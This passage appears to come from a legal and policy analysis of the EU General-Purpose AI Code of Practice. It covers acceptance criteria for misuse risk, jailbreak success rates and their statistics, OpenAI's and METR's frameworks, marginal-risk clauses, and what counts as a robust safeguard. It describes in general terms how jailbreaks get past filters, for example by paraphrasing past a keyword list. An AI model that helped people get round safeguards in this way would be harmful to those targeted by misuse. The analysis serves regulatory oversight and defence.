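Provider A fails even at the lower end of the interval. Whether Provider B passes depends on its safety margin, and it fails if it uses the upper end. To pass on that basis, it could have at most three successes in 1,000 attempts, which would put the upper end at about 0.87%.

Provider B could also test more. Ten successes in 2,000 attempts would still be 0.5%, but the upper end would fall to about 0.92%, and the unchanged filter would pass. This is legitimate because a larger test gives better information, provided the company does not keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. Provider A's strict limit would take a lot of testing to prove. Even with no successes in 1,000 attempts, the upper end would be 0.37%, and bringing it below 0.1% would take about 3,700 attempts without a success.

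The Code does not mention confidence intervals, so it does not expressly require Provider B to use the upper end of one. But Provider B's margin must account for the limits of the assessment, and the glossary lists large enough samples and statistical significance among the ways to show that test results are accurate. Provider B would have trouble defending a decision that ignored sampling error entirely. It could argue that the 1% already includes its margin, because it would actually tolerate 2%. For that argument to work, it would have to describe the margin in its Model Report.

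The uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests, because the calculation treats the attempts as independent and real attacks aren't. Suppose that 50 testers each tried 20 variations on one idea, and that the results within each group of 20 have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 1,000 attempts give about as much information as 208 independent ones. One success in 208 is still about 0.5%, but the upper end of the interval is now above 2.5%.

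Attackers also learn from each other. If all five successes came from the same trick, anyone who knows it may get through almost every time, and the 0.5% mainly reflects how many testers thought of it. Even without copying, a rate per attempt can mislead because one person can try many times. At 0.5%, a person who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance is 18% at Provider A's limit and 87% at Provider B's. Both companies chose to set their limits per attempt, though they could have set them per attacker.

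A third company, Provider C, could have the same filter and test result but no numerical limit for the filter. Its Framework might accept a model in this tier if the remaining risk is "low", and its staff might decide that five successes in 1,000 are consistent with that. It would be harder to show that Provider C had broken its own rule than that Provider A had, because Provider A's rule was stricter and more exact. This is one reason the AI Office can't just check whether companies keep to their own criteria. Measure 5.1 also raises the question of whether a filter that fails this often is "sufficiently robust".

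### Do companies mark their own work?

The obvious objection to the Code is that signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. The signatory defines the tiers, chooses the unit of measurement, estimates the risk, sets the safety margin and announces the result, and it earns money only if it releases the model. *Bounding the Black Box* cites Ebers's criticism of the AI Act in general, that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. It also cites Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argue that the Act conflates acceptable risk with trustworthiness, which requires institutions that people regard as legitimate. Their point would apply even if every company chose a sensible limit, because the people who would suffer from an attack had no say in it.

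The criteria a company sets for itself can also change. Some Frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which allows weaker safeguards if other available models already pose a comparable risk, and Measure 4.1 does not expressly forbid this. The Code also does not prevent a company from loosening a limit it is about to miss. Provider A could raise its limit from 0.1% to 1%, as long as it confirmed the new Framework at least two weeks before release and recorded how and why it made the change.

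Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, complain more generally that companies get detailed structural requirements for risk assessment but too little guidance on how to carry them out. Their reading of the Code is not always reliable. For example, they treat its trigger points as fixed thresholds of computing power, but signatories choose the trigger points themselves. Their complaint is fair when applied to tiers, because Provider A and Provider B could not learn from the Code which of their limits is better.

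The best reply to the objection is that Measure 4.1 requires signatories to justify how using their criteria "ensures" that each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This requirement only makes sense if a risk can meet the criteria and still be unacceptable. If "acceptable" only meant "within the company's criteria", the justification would be circular, because any criteria would ensure that. Provider B could accept a success rate of 50% and truthfully report that its model met the standard. The glossary supports this reading, since it describes acceptance criteria as something signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable, and does not define acceptability by them.

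Some of the Code's wording suggests that the provider decides. Measure 4.2 depends on what the signatory has determined, and in Commitment 5 signatories promise safeguards that keep risks acceptable "pursuant to Commitment 4", which refers back to that determination. A provider could therefore argue that a risk is acceptable once it has followed Commitment 4 properly. But following it properly includes giving a justification, and a circular justification would be weak.

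The Code does not define "acceptable", so it is less clear where an outside standard would come from. The AI Office can compare providers, however, because it sees every signatory's Framework without redactions. If one provider accepts ten times as many successful attacks as another for the same capabilities, the Office can ask why. The provider may have a good answer, such as close monitoring that catches most attackers after their first success. If it has no answer, the comparison is evidence against it. Comparison works less well if all the companies choose lax limits, and it could discourage a company from setting a strict limit that others would then have to justify exceeding.

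Outside evaluators are also a partial check, since they help verify the risk measurement but the company still chooses how much risk to accept. Unless an exception applies, they must test the model alongside the company's own staff, and the company must explain in its Model Report whether and how their input informed its decision to proceed.

### What Commitment 4 adds to the three readings

The strongest support for the procedural reading is that companies may estimate risk in words. If the drafters had wanted the AI Office to enforce a level of risk, they probably would not have let companies express it as "moderate". But the rule against proceeding does more than require companies to keep records. If Provider A published an excellent report on its 0.5% result and released the model anyway, it would be in breach under any of the readings.

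The word "ensures", the safety margin and the requirement of a positive finding before release all support the results reading. The margin is especially strong support, because an allowance for failing safeguards would be pointless if only the quality of the paperwork mattered. But the two providers are a problem for this reading. Their models and filters are identical, so the public faces the same danger from both, and a rule about results should treat them alike. Under Commitment 4, however, Provider A must stop and Provider B may be able to go ahead. Only the weaker version of the results reading, which sets a minimum and leaves the rest to the company, can explain the difference, and only if a 0.5% success rate meets that minimum.

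The standard each company sets for itself explains the different verdicts without such a minimum. Under Measure 4.2, a company that misses the level it defended cannot proceed. The Commission has already judged the Code of Practice adequate, so the AI Office would find it difficult to object merely because a company wrote its own criteria. It could still object that the criteria are too loose, citing the Code's requirement that companies justify them.

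## How signatories have set their own criteria

The AI Office can compare companies only if their criteria are specific enough and of a similar kind. Otherwise, it has to judge each company's argument separately.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a summary of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for both the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI aimed the framework at the "baseline legal requirements" of these laws. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

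Signatories promise the AI Office that they will implement their Framework, so if a company makes its stricter promises in another document, the Office has less to hold it to. The Office could still cite the Preparedness Framework as evidence of what OpenAI considers feasible, especially since OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. In simplified form, the tiers for the first two are:

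| Tier | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber-attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The model helps little more than public information or a search engine, or gives experts minor help | The model helps about as much as public resources, or gives material help with known methods of attack |
| 2 | The model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create a known threat | The model removes bottlenecks that stop small organisations from scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
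| 3 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help when connected to equipment | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |

The Code requires measurable tiers, and OpenAI's biological Tier 2 comes closest to meeting that requirement. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the model's help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A human uplift study could test this by comparing novices who use the model with novices who use only the 2021 tools. The cyber Tier 2 is harder to measure, because two competent testers could disagree about whether a target was "reasonably hardened".

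OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It argues that nuclear weapons require fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge, and that it can't fully study them outside a classified setting. These priorities are sensible, but the risk named in the Code also includes nuclear and radiological weapons, so OpenAI still has to explain why that part of the risk is acceptable.

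OpenAI has a more obvious gap on harmful manipulation, the third of the misuse risks. It calls its approach exploratory and publishes no tiers for manipulation. Of the four risks the Code specifies, it lists only the other three among those whose probability and severity it currently estimates. It argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand, which is plausible for something like a covert political campaign. But the Code requires tiers and an estimate for all four risks. Unless the full version of the Framework has them for manipulation, OpenAI falls short of the Code here, and the AI Office could establish that without deciding how much manipulation is acceptable.

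### From a test result to a decision

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels set in advance. Low scores can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier. If a score is high, OpenAI may look at further evidence, such as attacks by human experts, outside consultations and more resource-intensive tests by third parties, because the score alone doesn't prove that the model has reached the tier. The final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

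OpenAI makes two allowances for error that reduce the chance of underestimating a model's capabilities. It treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound, since better techniques may bring out more later. It also treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. The Code's safety margin must also allow for safeguards that fail, but the published summary gives no example of such an allowance. OpenAI states only that it considers whether its safeguards are sufficient when it judges the remaining risk.

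The summary also doesn't specify safeguards for each tier. OpenAI promises to tailor safeguards to the model and how it releases it, and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It doesn't publish those levels, or its estimates of when it will reach higher tiers. The Code requires a Framework to contain these estimates and the safeguards for each tier, but the AI Office receives the unredacted version, so their absence from a summary doesn't show a breach. From the summary, outsiders can see which capabilities worry OpenAI but can't tell how good a filter has to be before it would release a model with those capabilities.

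OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026) describes how the company follows EU rules but adds no acceptance criteria. Its main example of a safeguard is Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme meant to give legitimate defenders advanced cyber capabilities while reducing misuse. Since May, OpenAI has also worked with European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to give them its most advanced cyber models. Restricting access makes sense for cyber-attacks because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers and would lose them if everyone were refused.

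Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had named GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, as its first at the "Critical" cyber level of the Preparedness Framework, and would give only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities. The Critical level in the 2025 Preparedness Framework closely matches Tier 3 in the Framework summary, the highest cyber tier OpenAI has published. The Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so if Astra is in Tier 3, OpenAI would need to define a fourth before placing it on the EU market.

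The restriction on Astra is a strong safeguard, but nothing in the May summary committed OpenAI to it. If the Code is read as holding signatories to standards they set themselves, OpenAI should have decided beforehand what a Tier 3 model requires. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether a decision followed the criteria or was made at the time of release.

### A template with the safeguards filled in

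METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, shows what a more specific Framework could look like. For both biological and cyber misuse, it defines a tier and lists the safeguards the developer needs before release.

| | OpenAI's public summary, May 2026 | METR's template, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological tier | Tier 2: help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with weapons that could kill more than 100 people |
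| Cyber tier | Tier 2: automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Half of the time, the model solves attack challenges that take a median human expert eight hours |
| Evidence that a model is in the tier | Scores set in advance, further evidence and an overall judgement | Biology: test scores similar to those of three named models. Cyber: the 50% success rate |
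| Safeguards before release | Measures tailored to the model and its release | Both: identity checks for users who want the dangerous capabilities, monitoring, refusals and filters |

METR also sets a demanding standard for biological safeguards. The developer should verify that thousands of hours of attacks by testers have not produced a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards in general, not just for one question. For cyber misuse, the template's standard is "best-effort" refusals and filters. A company that used the template would therefore have a rough threshold for one misuse risk and almost none for another. The Code allows this because it requires appropriate safeguards, not the same standard for every risk. But the company would have to justify the difference itself, since METR doesn't provide a justification.

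Like OpenAI, METR narrows the weapons category. It leaves out nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to obtain, and radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people. These similar choices suggest that the AI Office will see this narrowing in other Frameworks too.

The template is a poor guide to what the Code requires in substance. METR warns that the template's example safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers. In a revised version from November 2025, METR added that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. Signatories commit to a state-of-the-art Framework, so METR's statement casts doubt on whether a company could meet that commitment by copying the template unchanged.

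The revision is more useful as a guide to the rules because it marks which passages come from the Code, which come from California's law and which METR added. It also schedules the lighter tests during development at specific points, including at each doubling of effective computing power, at the end of each later training phase, and just before a new team gets access. OpenAI's summary mentions only two possible triggers, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe the risk has changed materially. Both approaches may fit the Code, but METR's schedule is easier to check.

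### How much do companies agree?

Some evidence suggests that the leading companies agree on when to start worrying about biological misuse. METR notes that Anthropic (Claude Opus 4), OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) each decided, as a precaution, that its best model might have reached the company's own biological threshold. All three had reached this conclusion by August 2025 and had put corresponding safeguards in place.

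METR's template makes this agreement measurable. Any model that performs about as well as those three on biological tests counts as being in the tier, unless better evidence, such as an uplift study in a real laboratory, shows otherwise. The AI Office could use the same method. If a new model matched the 2025 models on biological tests and its provider still placed it in a harmless tier, the Office would have good reason to ask why.

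But the companies did not reach their views independently. OpenAI writes that its approach draws on industry best practices and on METR's proposal for "Responsible Scaling Policies", which link safeguards to a model's capabilities. It also works with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies that borrow from the same sources will tend to produce similar tiers whether or not the tiers are right, so their agreement is better evidence of normal industry practice than of where the danger begins.

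Companies can also agree on a model's tier and still require different safeguards. For example, two companies can both conclude that a model might help a novice make a weapon, but set very different requirements for their filters.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is an older, broader comparison. It collects passages relevant to each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. The passages come from over a dozen companies' public documents, including safety frameworks and model cards, which are reports on individual models. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies.

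By this count, most of the draft had some precedent in the industry, but the threshold was low. Five companies are fewer than half of the sample, and a relevant passage might only mention the subject without making a firm commitment. Stelling and colleagues did not intend their report to indicate legal compliance. They also compared the companies with a draft that had 16 commitments, while the final text has ten. Their sample included Meta, which did not sign the Code, so not all the precedents they found came from signatories.

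Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare across providers. Safety claims depend on decisions about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and in her view providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without prescribing them.

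Her complaint fits OpenAI's public summary well, since the summary doesn't define its acceptable level and so nobody can compare that level with anything. It is less convincing as a description of what signatories must tell the AI Office, since they have to justify both their criteria and each decision to proceed. However, a complete justification can still use terms that no other company uses. A common vocabulary would help the Office most with Frameworks under which the signatory decides by an overall judgement.

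### Comparing a model with an older one

Appendix 2 of the Code also lets a company judge a model partly by comparing it with another, if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. This reduces some of the company's duties. For example, it need not give outside evaluators access to the model after release for that risk. OpenAI's summary also lists "similarly safe or safer" status as a reason not to update a Model Report at the usual six-month check.

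A reference model must have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, unless it was on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues add that the signatory must know enough about the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, but for another company's model only if the signatory has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.

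The new model must also meet three conditions. First, the signatory must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art light-weight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, though the signatory may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known difference between the two models, including in safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher.

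The condition on differences stops a provider from using Appendix 2 to weaken its protection against misuse. For example, a provider might release a smaller version of its main model with the same biology abilities but no output filter. Even if the benchmark scores were identical, the missing filter would be a known difference that could materially raise the risk. Letting people download a model that was previously available only through the provider's servers would probably also fail the condition. The provider could no longer filter or monitor the model's use, and the Code lists the method of release among the sources of risk.

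The exception for models released before the Code is more generous. Providers of these models have until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so for about two years a company can use an older model as a standard of safety before it has to show that the model is safe. A long time on the market without a known disaster is some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare attacks. Most of the protection comes from the condition that there are no other reasonable grounds for concern.

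This will matter less over time. A new flagship model usually scores higher than its predecessors, so its provider can't use the comparison, at least for risks that grow with capability. The rule mostly helps smaller or cheaper models, which may match a flagship from a year or two earlier.

If each model could serve as the reference for the next, a company could still end up with a model much riskier than the original by disregarding a small increase in risk each time. The Code seems to prevent this, because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped parts of it arguably hasn't. But the Code doesn't directly address chains of reference models.

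A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete the work it had skipped. Six months is a long time when the cause is an attack that works on both models, but the deadline covers only the skipped work. The separate rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks still applies.

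### Comparing a model with rivals' models

A marginal-risk clause lets a company weaken its safeguards because other models pose a similar risk. This also relies on comparison, but in this case the other models may be dangerous.

Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public summary of its Framework for the Code doesn't include this provision, so OpenAI would have trouble relying on it for a release in the EU unless the full version includes it.

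OpenAI's definition of biological Tier 2 gives some protection against gradual loosening. Because it compares the model with the tools of 2021, a rival's release can't move an OpenAI model into a lower tier. The cyber Tier 1 lacks this protection because it refers to "publicly available resources", which improve whenever somebody publishes a better model.

The Code doesn't mention marginal-risk clauses, but its commitment on securing models against theft contains a rule with the same logic. A signatory doesn't have to meet that commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The drafters could therefore have written a similar exemption into the commitment on misuse safeguards, but they didn't. A provider can reply that the exemption shows the drafters accepted the principle, but it is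 harder to explain why they would have applied it to misuse without writing it down.

The AI Office discussed these clauses with the Signatory Taskforce on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office emphasised that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The report of the meeting came out on 3 August, the day after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

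CADE describes clauses that let a provider consider advancing its model's capabilities when competitors deploy potentially unsafe systems. This differs somewhat from claiming that a weaker safeguard would do no harm. A company might accept that its more capable model would add to the danger, but argue that holding back alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. That argument about competition is much harder to test than the claim of no harm.

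### Does a rival's weak safeguard make a difference?

The case for marginal-risk clauses is strongest when anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its refusals. A company's strict filter then mostly inconveniences its own customers, since it may block a virologist's legitimate question while an attacker uses the other model. The Code's definitions give this argument some support, because they refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, and a model that offers nothing new arguably doesn't lower them. The Code also requires signatories to gather information from outside their own models, for example by analysing the capabilities of competing ones.

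The argument is weaker when the rival model has safeguards too. Suppose 100 people try to misuse Model A, whose filter lets 1% through. Its provider considers a cheaper filter that would let 10% through, because Model B, which has the same dangerous abilities, already lets 10% through. The table shows how many of the 100 would succeed, assuming each gets one chance per model and success on one model doesn't depend on success on the other.

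| What blocked attackers do next | Model A lets 1% through | Model A lets 10% through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They give up | 1 | 10 |
| Half try Model B | about 6 | about 15 |
| All try Model B | about 11 | 19 |
| All try a model with no safeguards | 100 | 100 |

Even if every blocked attacker tries Model B, the weaker filter on Model A raises the number who succeed from about 11 to 19, because attackers get two good chances. Model A's filter makes no difference only in the last row. The increase depends on the assumption that an attacker's chances of success on the two models are independent. If instead the same ten skilled people can get past any filter as weak as Model B's, and all of them would try both models, ten succeed whichever filter Model A has. A provider relying on a marginal-risk clause would therefore need evidence about how attackers behave as well as about the rival model.

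Good evidence about the rival model is hard to get, because a company can test a competitor's product from the outside but can't see how the competitor monitors users or whom it bans. Appendix 2 allows a comparison only when the signatory has detailed knowledge of the other model. It would be odd to require less knowledge when the comparison is used to justify weaker protection.

Marginal-risk clauses can also push risk upwards across the industry. If each company may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, seven releases at that limit would make the riskiest model almost twice as risky as at the start (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), though each company kept to its own rule. A stricter clause, under which no company may exceed the existing maximum, avoids this growth but still lets the least careful company set the level for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective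 than the other developer is better, but OpenAI decides how much more protective to be.

Supporters can point out that refusing all such clauses also has drawbacks. If careful companies lose customers to careless ones, more people will use models with weak safeguards, including people who want to misuse them. This is a serious consideration for a provider deciding whether to leave a market, but a weaker reason to loosen a particular filter, since few customers choose a model because it will explain how to grow a pathogen. Strict filters drive customers away mainly by refusing legitimate requests, and a company can reduce those mistakes without weakening its protection against real attacks.

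The Code's wording favours a narrow use of the clauses, because signatories must ensure that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which puts the focus on each company's own model. A provider could argue that harm somebody would have caused anyway doesn't stem from its model, but that argument works only if another route to the same harm was actually available and just as good.

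The AI Office's position is consistent with this reading, although "exceptional circumstances" is vague. Some model will nearly always have weaker safeguards, so if that were enough, the exception would apply most of the time. A more defensible test would require a specific model that is already available, comparable in its dangerous abilities and effectively unprotected, along with evidence that the provider's own safeguard no longer makes a difference.

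It is also unclear how binding the statement is. Signatories accept that the Code must be interpreted in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act, but a remark at a Taskforce meeting may not count as guidance. Still, the Office has told companies that some criteria are acceptable only within limits, even if a company writes them down and follows them. That is hard to reconcile with the procedural reading, which lets each company decide the content of its criteria.

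## What the wording demands of a safeguard

A signatory with defensible criteria must still show that its safeguards meet them. Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the provider releases and distributes the model. Several of these words have a special meaning in the Code or depend on another part of it.

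### "Including" and "appropriate"

In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires and signals that there may be more. In ordinary English, it often just introduces an illustration. An "appropriate" safeguard must therefore be robust against attack, but a robust safeguard can still fall short. A filter might withstand every jailbreak but cover only chemistry, when the model is just as dangerous in biology. A safeguard might also have bad side effects. Samwald and colleagues note, for instance, that training a model on examples of undesirable behaviour can make such behaviour harder to spot later.

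The list of eight safeguards in Measure 5.1 opens with a different word, "examples". The glossary doesn't make examples a minimum, so a signatory may use none of the eight. The drafters used both words within a few lines of each other, which suggests the difference is deliberate. In practice, a company would struggle to avoid everything on the list, because its last item covers any "other emerging safety mitigations".

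Under the final Code's glossary, a measure is "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Suitability and necessity are the first two steps of the proportionality test in EU law, which courts use to decide whether a measure goes too far. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) sets out all three steps as a drafting principle. The final definition omits the third, that a measure should not be excessively burdensome.

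A filter that catches nothing is not suitable. The meaning of "necessary" is less clear. In a proportionality test, a measure is necessary if no less burdensome one would work equally well. If the word has that meaning here, a company may choose the cheaper of two equally good filters, but it can't use cost to justify a worse filter when only the better one achieves the aim.

The same word counts against safeguards that block too much. Refusing every question about biology would stop some attackers, but it would also block doctors and students. It isn't necessary if a narrower filter would stop the same attackers. Recital (f) encourages narrow methods, such as reducing biosecurity risks without "unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and notes that they take more technical effort. It describes them as progress in the field but doesn't require them, so a company with a crude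 but effective filter is probably not in breach.

### Best practice and the state of the art

Under the glossary's definition, a measure can be appropriate by following best practice, by matching the state of the art, or by using something more innovative than either. People often use "best practice" and "state of the art" interchangeably, but they have different meanings in the Code.

Under the Code, best practice means the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best for assessing and mitigating that risk at a given time. It therefore depends on the opinion of a handful of companies, including any that haven't signed the Code. If they all used weak filters and regarded them as the best available, weak filters would be best practice.

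The state of the art is the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, and goes beyond best practice. It doesn't depend on what companies accept, so a better filter published by a university laboratory could qualify even if no provider uses it.

The state of the art and best practice both change over time. If a laboratory publishes a method in January that halves the number of successful jailbreaks, and most providers have adopted it by December, the method goes from state of the art to best practice within the year. A company that kept its old filter all year may have fallen below best practice.

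None of the three options in the definition of "appropriate" falls below best practice, which suggests that best practice is the minimum. Recital (a) makes this less certain, because Signatories recognise there that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk.

A strict reader would take the Code to require state-of-the-art safeguards unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk. That exception would rarely help a provider whose model has dangerous abilities, because no filter that people can jailbreak conclusively rules out a risk. It better fits a company that keeps its model off the market, since nobody outside can misuse the model unless it leaks. A company whose model fails simple biology questions even after serious attempts to improve its answers may also not need an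 elaborate biology filter.

A provider probably meets Commitment 5 if a best-practice filter makes the risk acceptable. The recital says the state of the art is "often" needed, not always, and it speaks of ruling risk out, while Commitment 5 requires only acceptable risk. A recital also can't add a duty to the commitment. But a provider that chooses a less advanced safeguard for a dangerous model should expect to explain why it doesn't need the state of the art.

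### Where the state of the art is compulsory

The European Commission describes the chapter as a set of concrete state-of-the-art practices. That is accurate for most of the risk assessment work, but the drafters worded the safeguard requirements differently.

| Task | Standard in the Code |
| --- | --- |
| Writing and updating the Framework | State of the art |
| Testing the model | At least state of the art |
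| Modelling how harm could come about | At least state of the art |
| Estimating probability and severity | At least state of the art |
| Bringing out the model's full abilities in tests | At least state of the art |
| Testing how well safeguards work | At least state of the art |
| Safeguards against misuse | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust |
| Safeguards against theft of the model | Appropriate to meet a stated security goal |

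Signatories must use the most advanced methods to find out how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work, but they may use older methods to make it safer. This follows Article 55(1), which requires state-of-the-art methods for testing but not for the general duty to mitigate risks.

The strict standard for testing still affects the choice of safeguard. Suppose a company uses a keyword filter, which blocks any message containing a word from a list. Measure 5.1 doesn't prohibit such an old-fashioned safeguard, but competent testers would get past it within minutes by describing a nerve agent without naming it. The company would have to include that result in its Model Report. The filter would then be defensible only if the company didn't depend on it, perhaps because the model knew too little chemistry to be dangerous.

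A provider could meet every testing duty with mediocre safeguards, as long as the remaining risk was acceptable. Critics might object that the Framework must be state of the art and must describe the safeguards needed at each risk tier, so a Framework that prescribes outdated filters can't be state of the art.

The argument has some merit, but the Framework needs only a "high-level description" of those safeguards. "State-of-the-art" also seems to describe the company's whole system for managing risk, which could be excellent even if one filter was ordinary. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* supports this reading. Its proposed recital text stated that a state-of-the-art Framework need not be the most detailed, thorough or conservative one, provided that it responded proportionately to the risks. The final recitals omit that explanation, so it only suggests what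 the drafters thought in March 2025.

### What changed after the third draft

The third draft was the last version that the drafters published before the final text, and it did require state-of-the-art safeguards.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard for safeguards | "Proportionate and state-of-the-art" | "Appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" |
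| Risk that is already acceptable | Consider whether it warrants further mitigation | No further step |
| Releasing the model in stages | Best efforts to do so, as necessary | One of the eight examples |
| Planned safeguards for each risk tier | As much detail as the science allows | High-level description |
| Acceptance criteria | In line with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or with AI Office guidance, where available | Described and justified by the signatory |
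| Protection against theft | At least security level 3 on a scale by RAND, a US research organisation | A defined attacker and a list of measures |

Most of the changes give signatories more freedom. The first is the most important for misuse because it moved the reference to the state of the art from a commitment to a recital and added the word "often". The change to acceptance criteria also matters because it removed a link to standards that outside bodies had endorsed. The third draft had already dropped an earlier requirement that all signatories define their risk tiers on a fixed and comparable scale.

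The final text is stricter than the draft about when a company may proceed, though it seems to relax the standard for the individual safeguards on which that decision depends. In the draft, the comparison between a model's risks and the company's criteria had to "inform" the decision. Now a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

The drafting history is good evidence that Measure 5.1 does not contain a hidden duty to use state-of-the-art safeguards, since the drafters removed such a duty from the text. It is weaker evidence that they wanted to accept worse safeguards. They had promised to simplify the text, and may have seen "appropriate" as a simpler word that covered the state of the art whenever the risk called for it. "Sufficiently robust" may also be more useful than the phrase it replaced, because attackers might get past even the most advanced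 filter every time.

The draft also helps explain why Measure 5.1 contains no number. It removed all performance indicators and stated that readers should not expect any in the final version. It dropped one of them, a percentage target for exploratory research, because the target was "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit the number without serving its purpose. A maximum jailbreak rate would have the same weakness, because a company could meet a 1% limit by including many clumsy attacks in the test.

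### Thieves and jailbreakers

Under Commitment 6, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security must keep out. These must include insiders and a group of outside thieves, defined as roughly ten professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major infrastructure for cyber-attacks already in place, but no access to the company.

An appendix lists 25 objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. One objective is to prevent people from copying model parameters to devices the company doesn't manage, and the listed measure is access control with alerts. A company that uses a substitute, for instance because its computers are set up differently, must justify it in the Model Report.

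| | Theft | Misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum attacker | Insiders, and ten professionals with €1 million | None |
| List of measures | 25 objectives with measures attached | Eight examples |
| Using other measures | Only if they achieve the same objective | Always allowed |
| Using every listed measure | Not enough if the Security Goal needs more | Not enough if the safeguards aren't robust |

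A comparable rule for jailbreaks might require filters to withstand attacks by a biology graduate with 200 hours and €10,000. Testers could check this by hiring biology graduates to attack the filters within those limits. Without such a rule, one company can test against hobbyists and another against professionals, and both can call their filters robust.

There are good reasons for the difference. Companies of every kind have used measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication for years, so the drafters could list them with some confidence. Defences against jailbreaks are new, and recital (f) describes finding the most effective safety methods as still "an evolving challenge". The people who misuse models also vary more than the people who steal them. A novice trying to grow a pathogen and a state-backed group running a propaganda campaign need different help and have different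 resources, so a single minimum attacker would not represent both well.

A thief also gets the whole model permanently, with no filter or monitoring, while a jailbreaker gets answers only until the provider notices. It is therefore reasonable to plan for stronger attackers when guarding against theft than against jailbreaking. But ten professionals with €1 million have little reason to break into a data centre if they can get the same help by rephrasing a question.

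Other provisions of the Code partly fill the gap that Measure 5.1 leaves about attackers. Signatories must write scenarios of how each risk could materialise, and their tests must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the "misuse actors" in those scenarios could. The Code also lists the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk. A signatory therefore has to describe its likely attackers, although it writes the description itself.

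A company's description of the attacker can be wrong. Suppose its scenario assumes a single student with a free weekend, and its filter holds for a weekend but fails after two weeks. If groups with months to spare are trying to misuse similar models, the company has tested against the wrong attacker, and its filter would pass the test but not stop those groups.

### Models that anyone can download

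Measure 5.1 ends by requiring signatories to take the release and distribution strategy into account. A provider that publishes its model's weights (its learned parameters) could read this as a concession, arguing that it can't filter or monitor what people do on their own computers and so should have to do only what is possible. The third draft offers some support for this reading, since its drafting principles allow for "the different tools providers have available" when weights are freely released.

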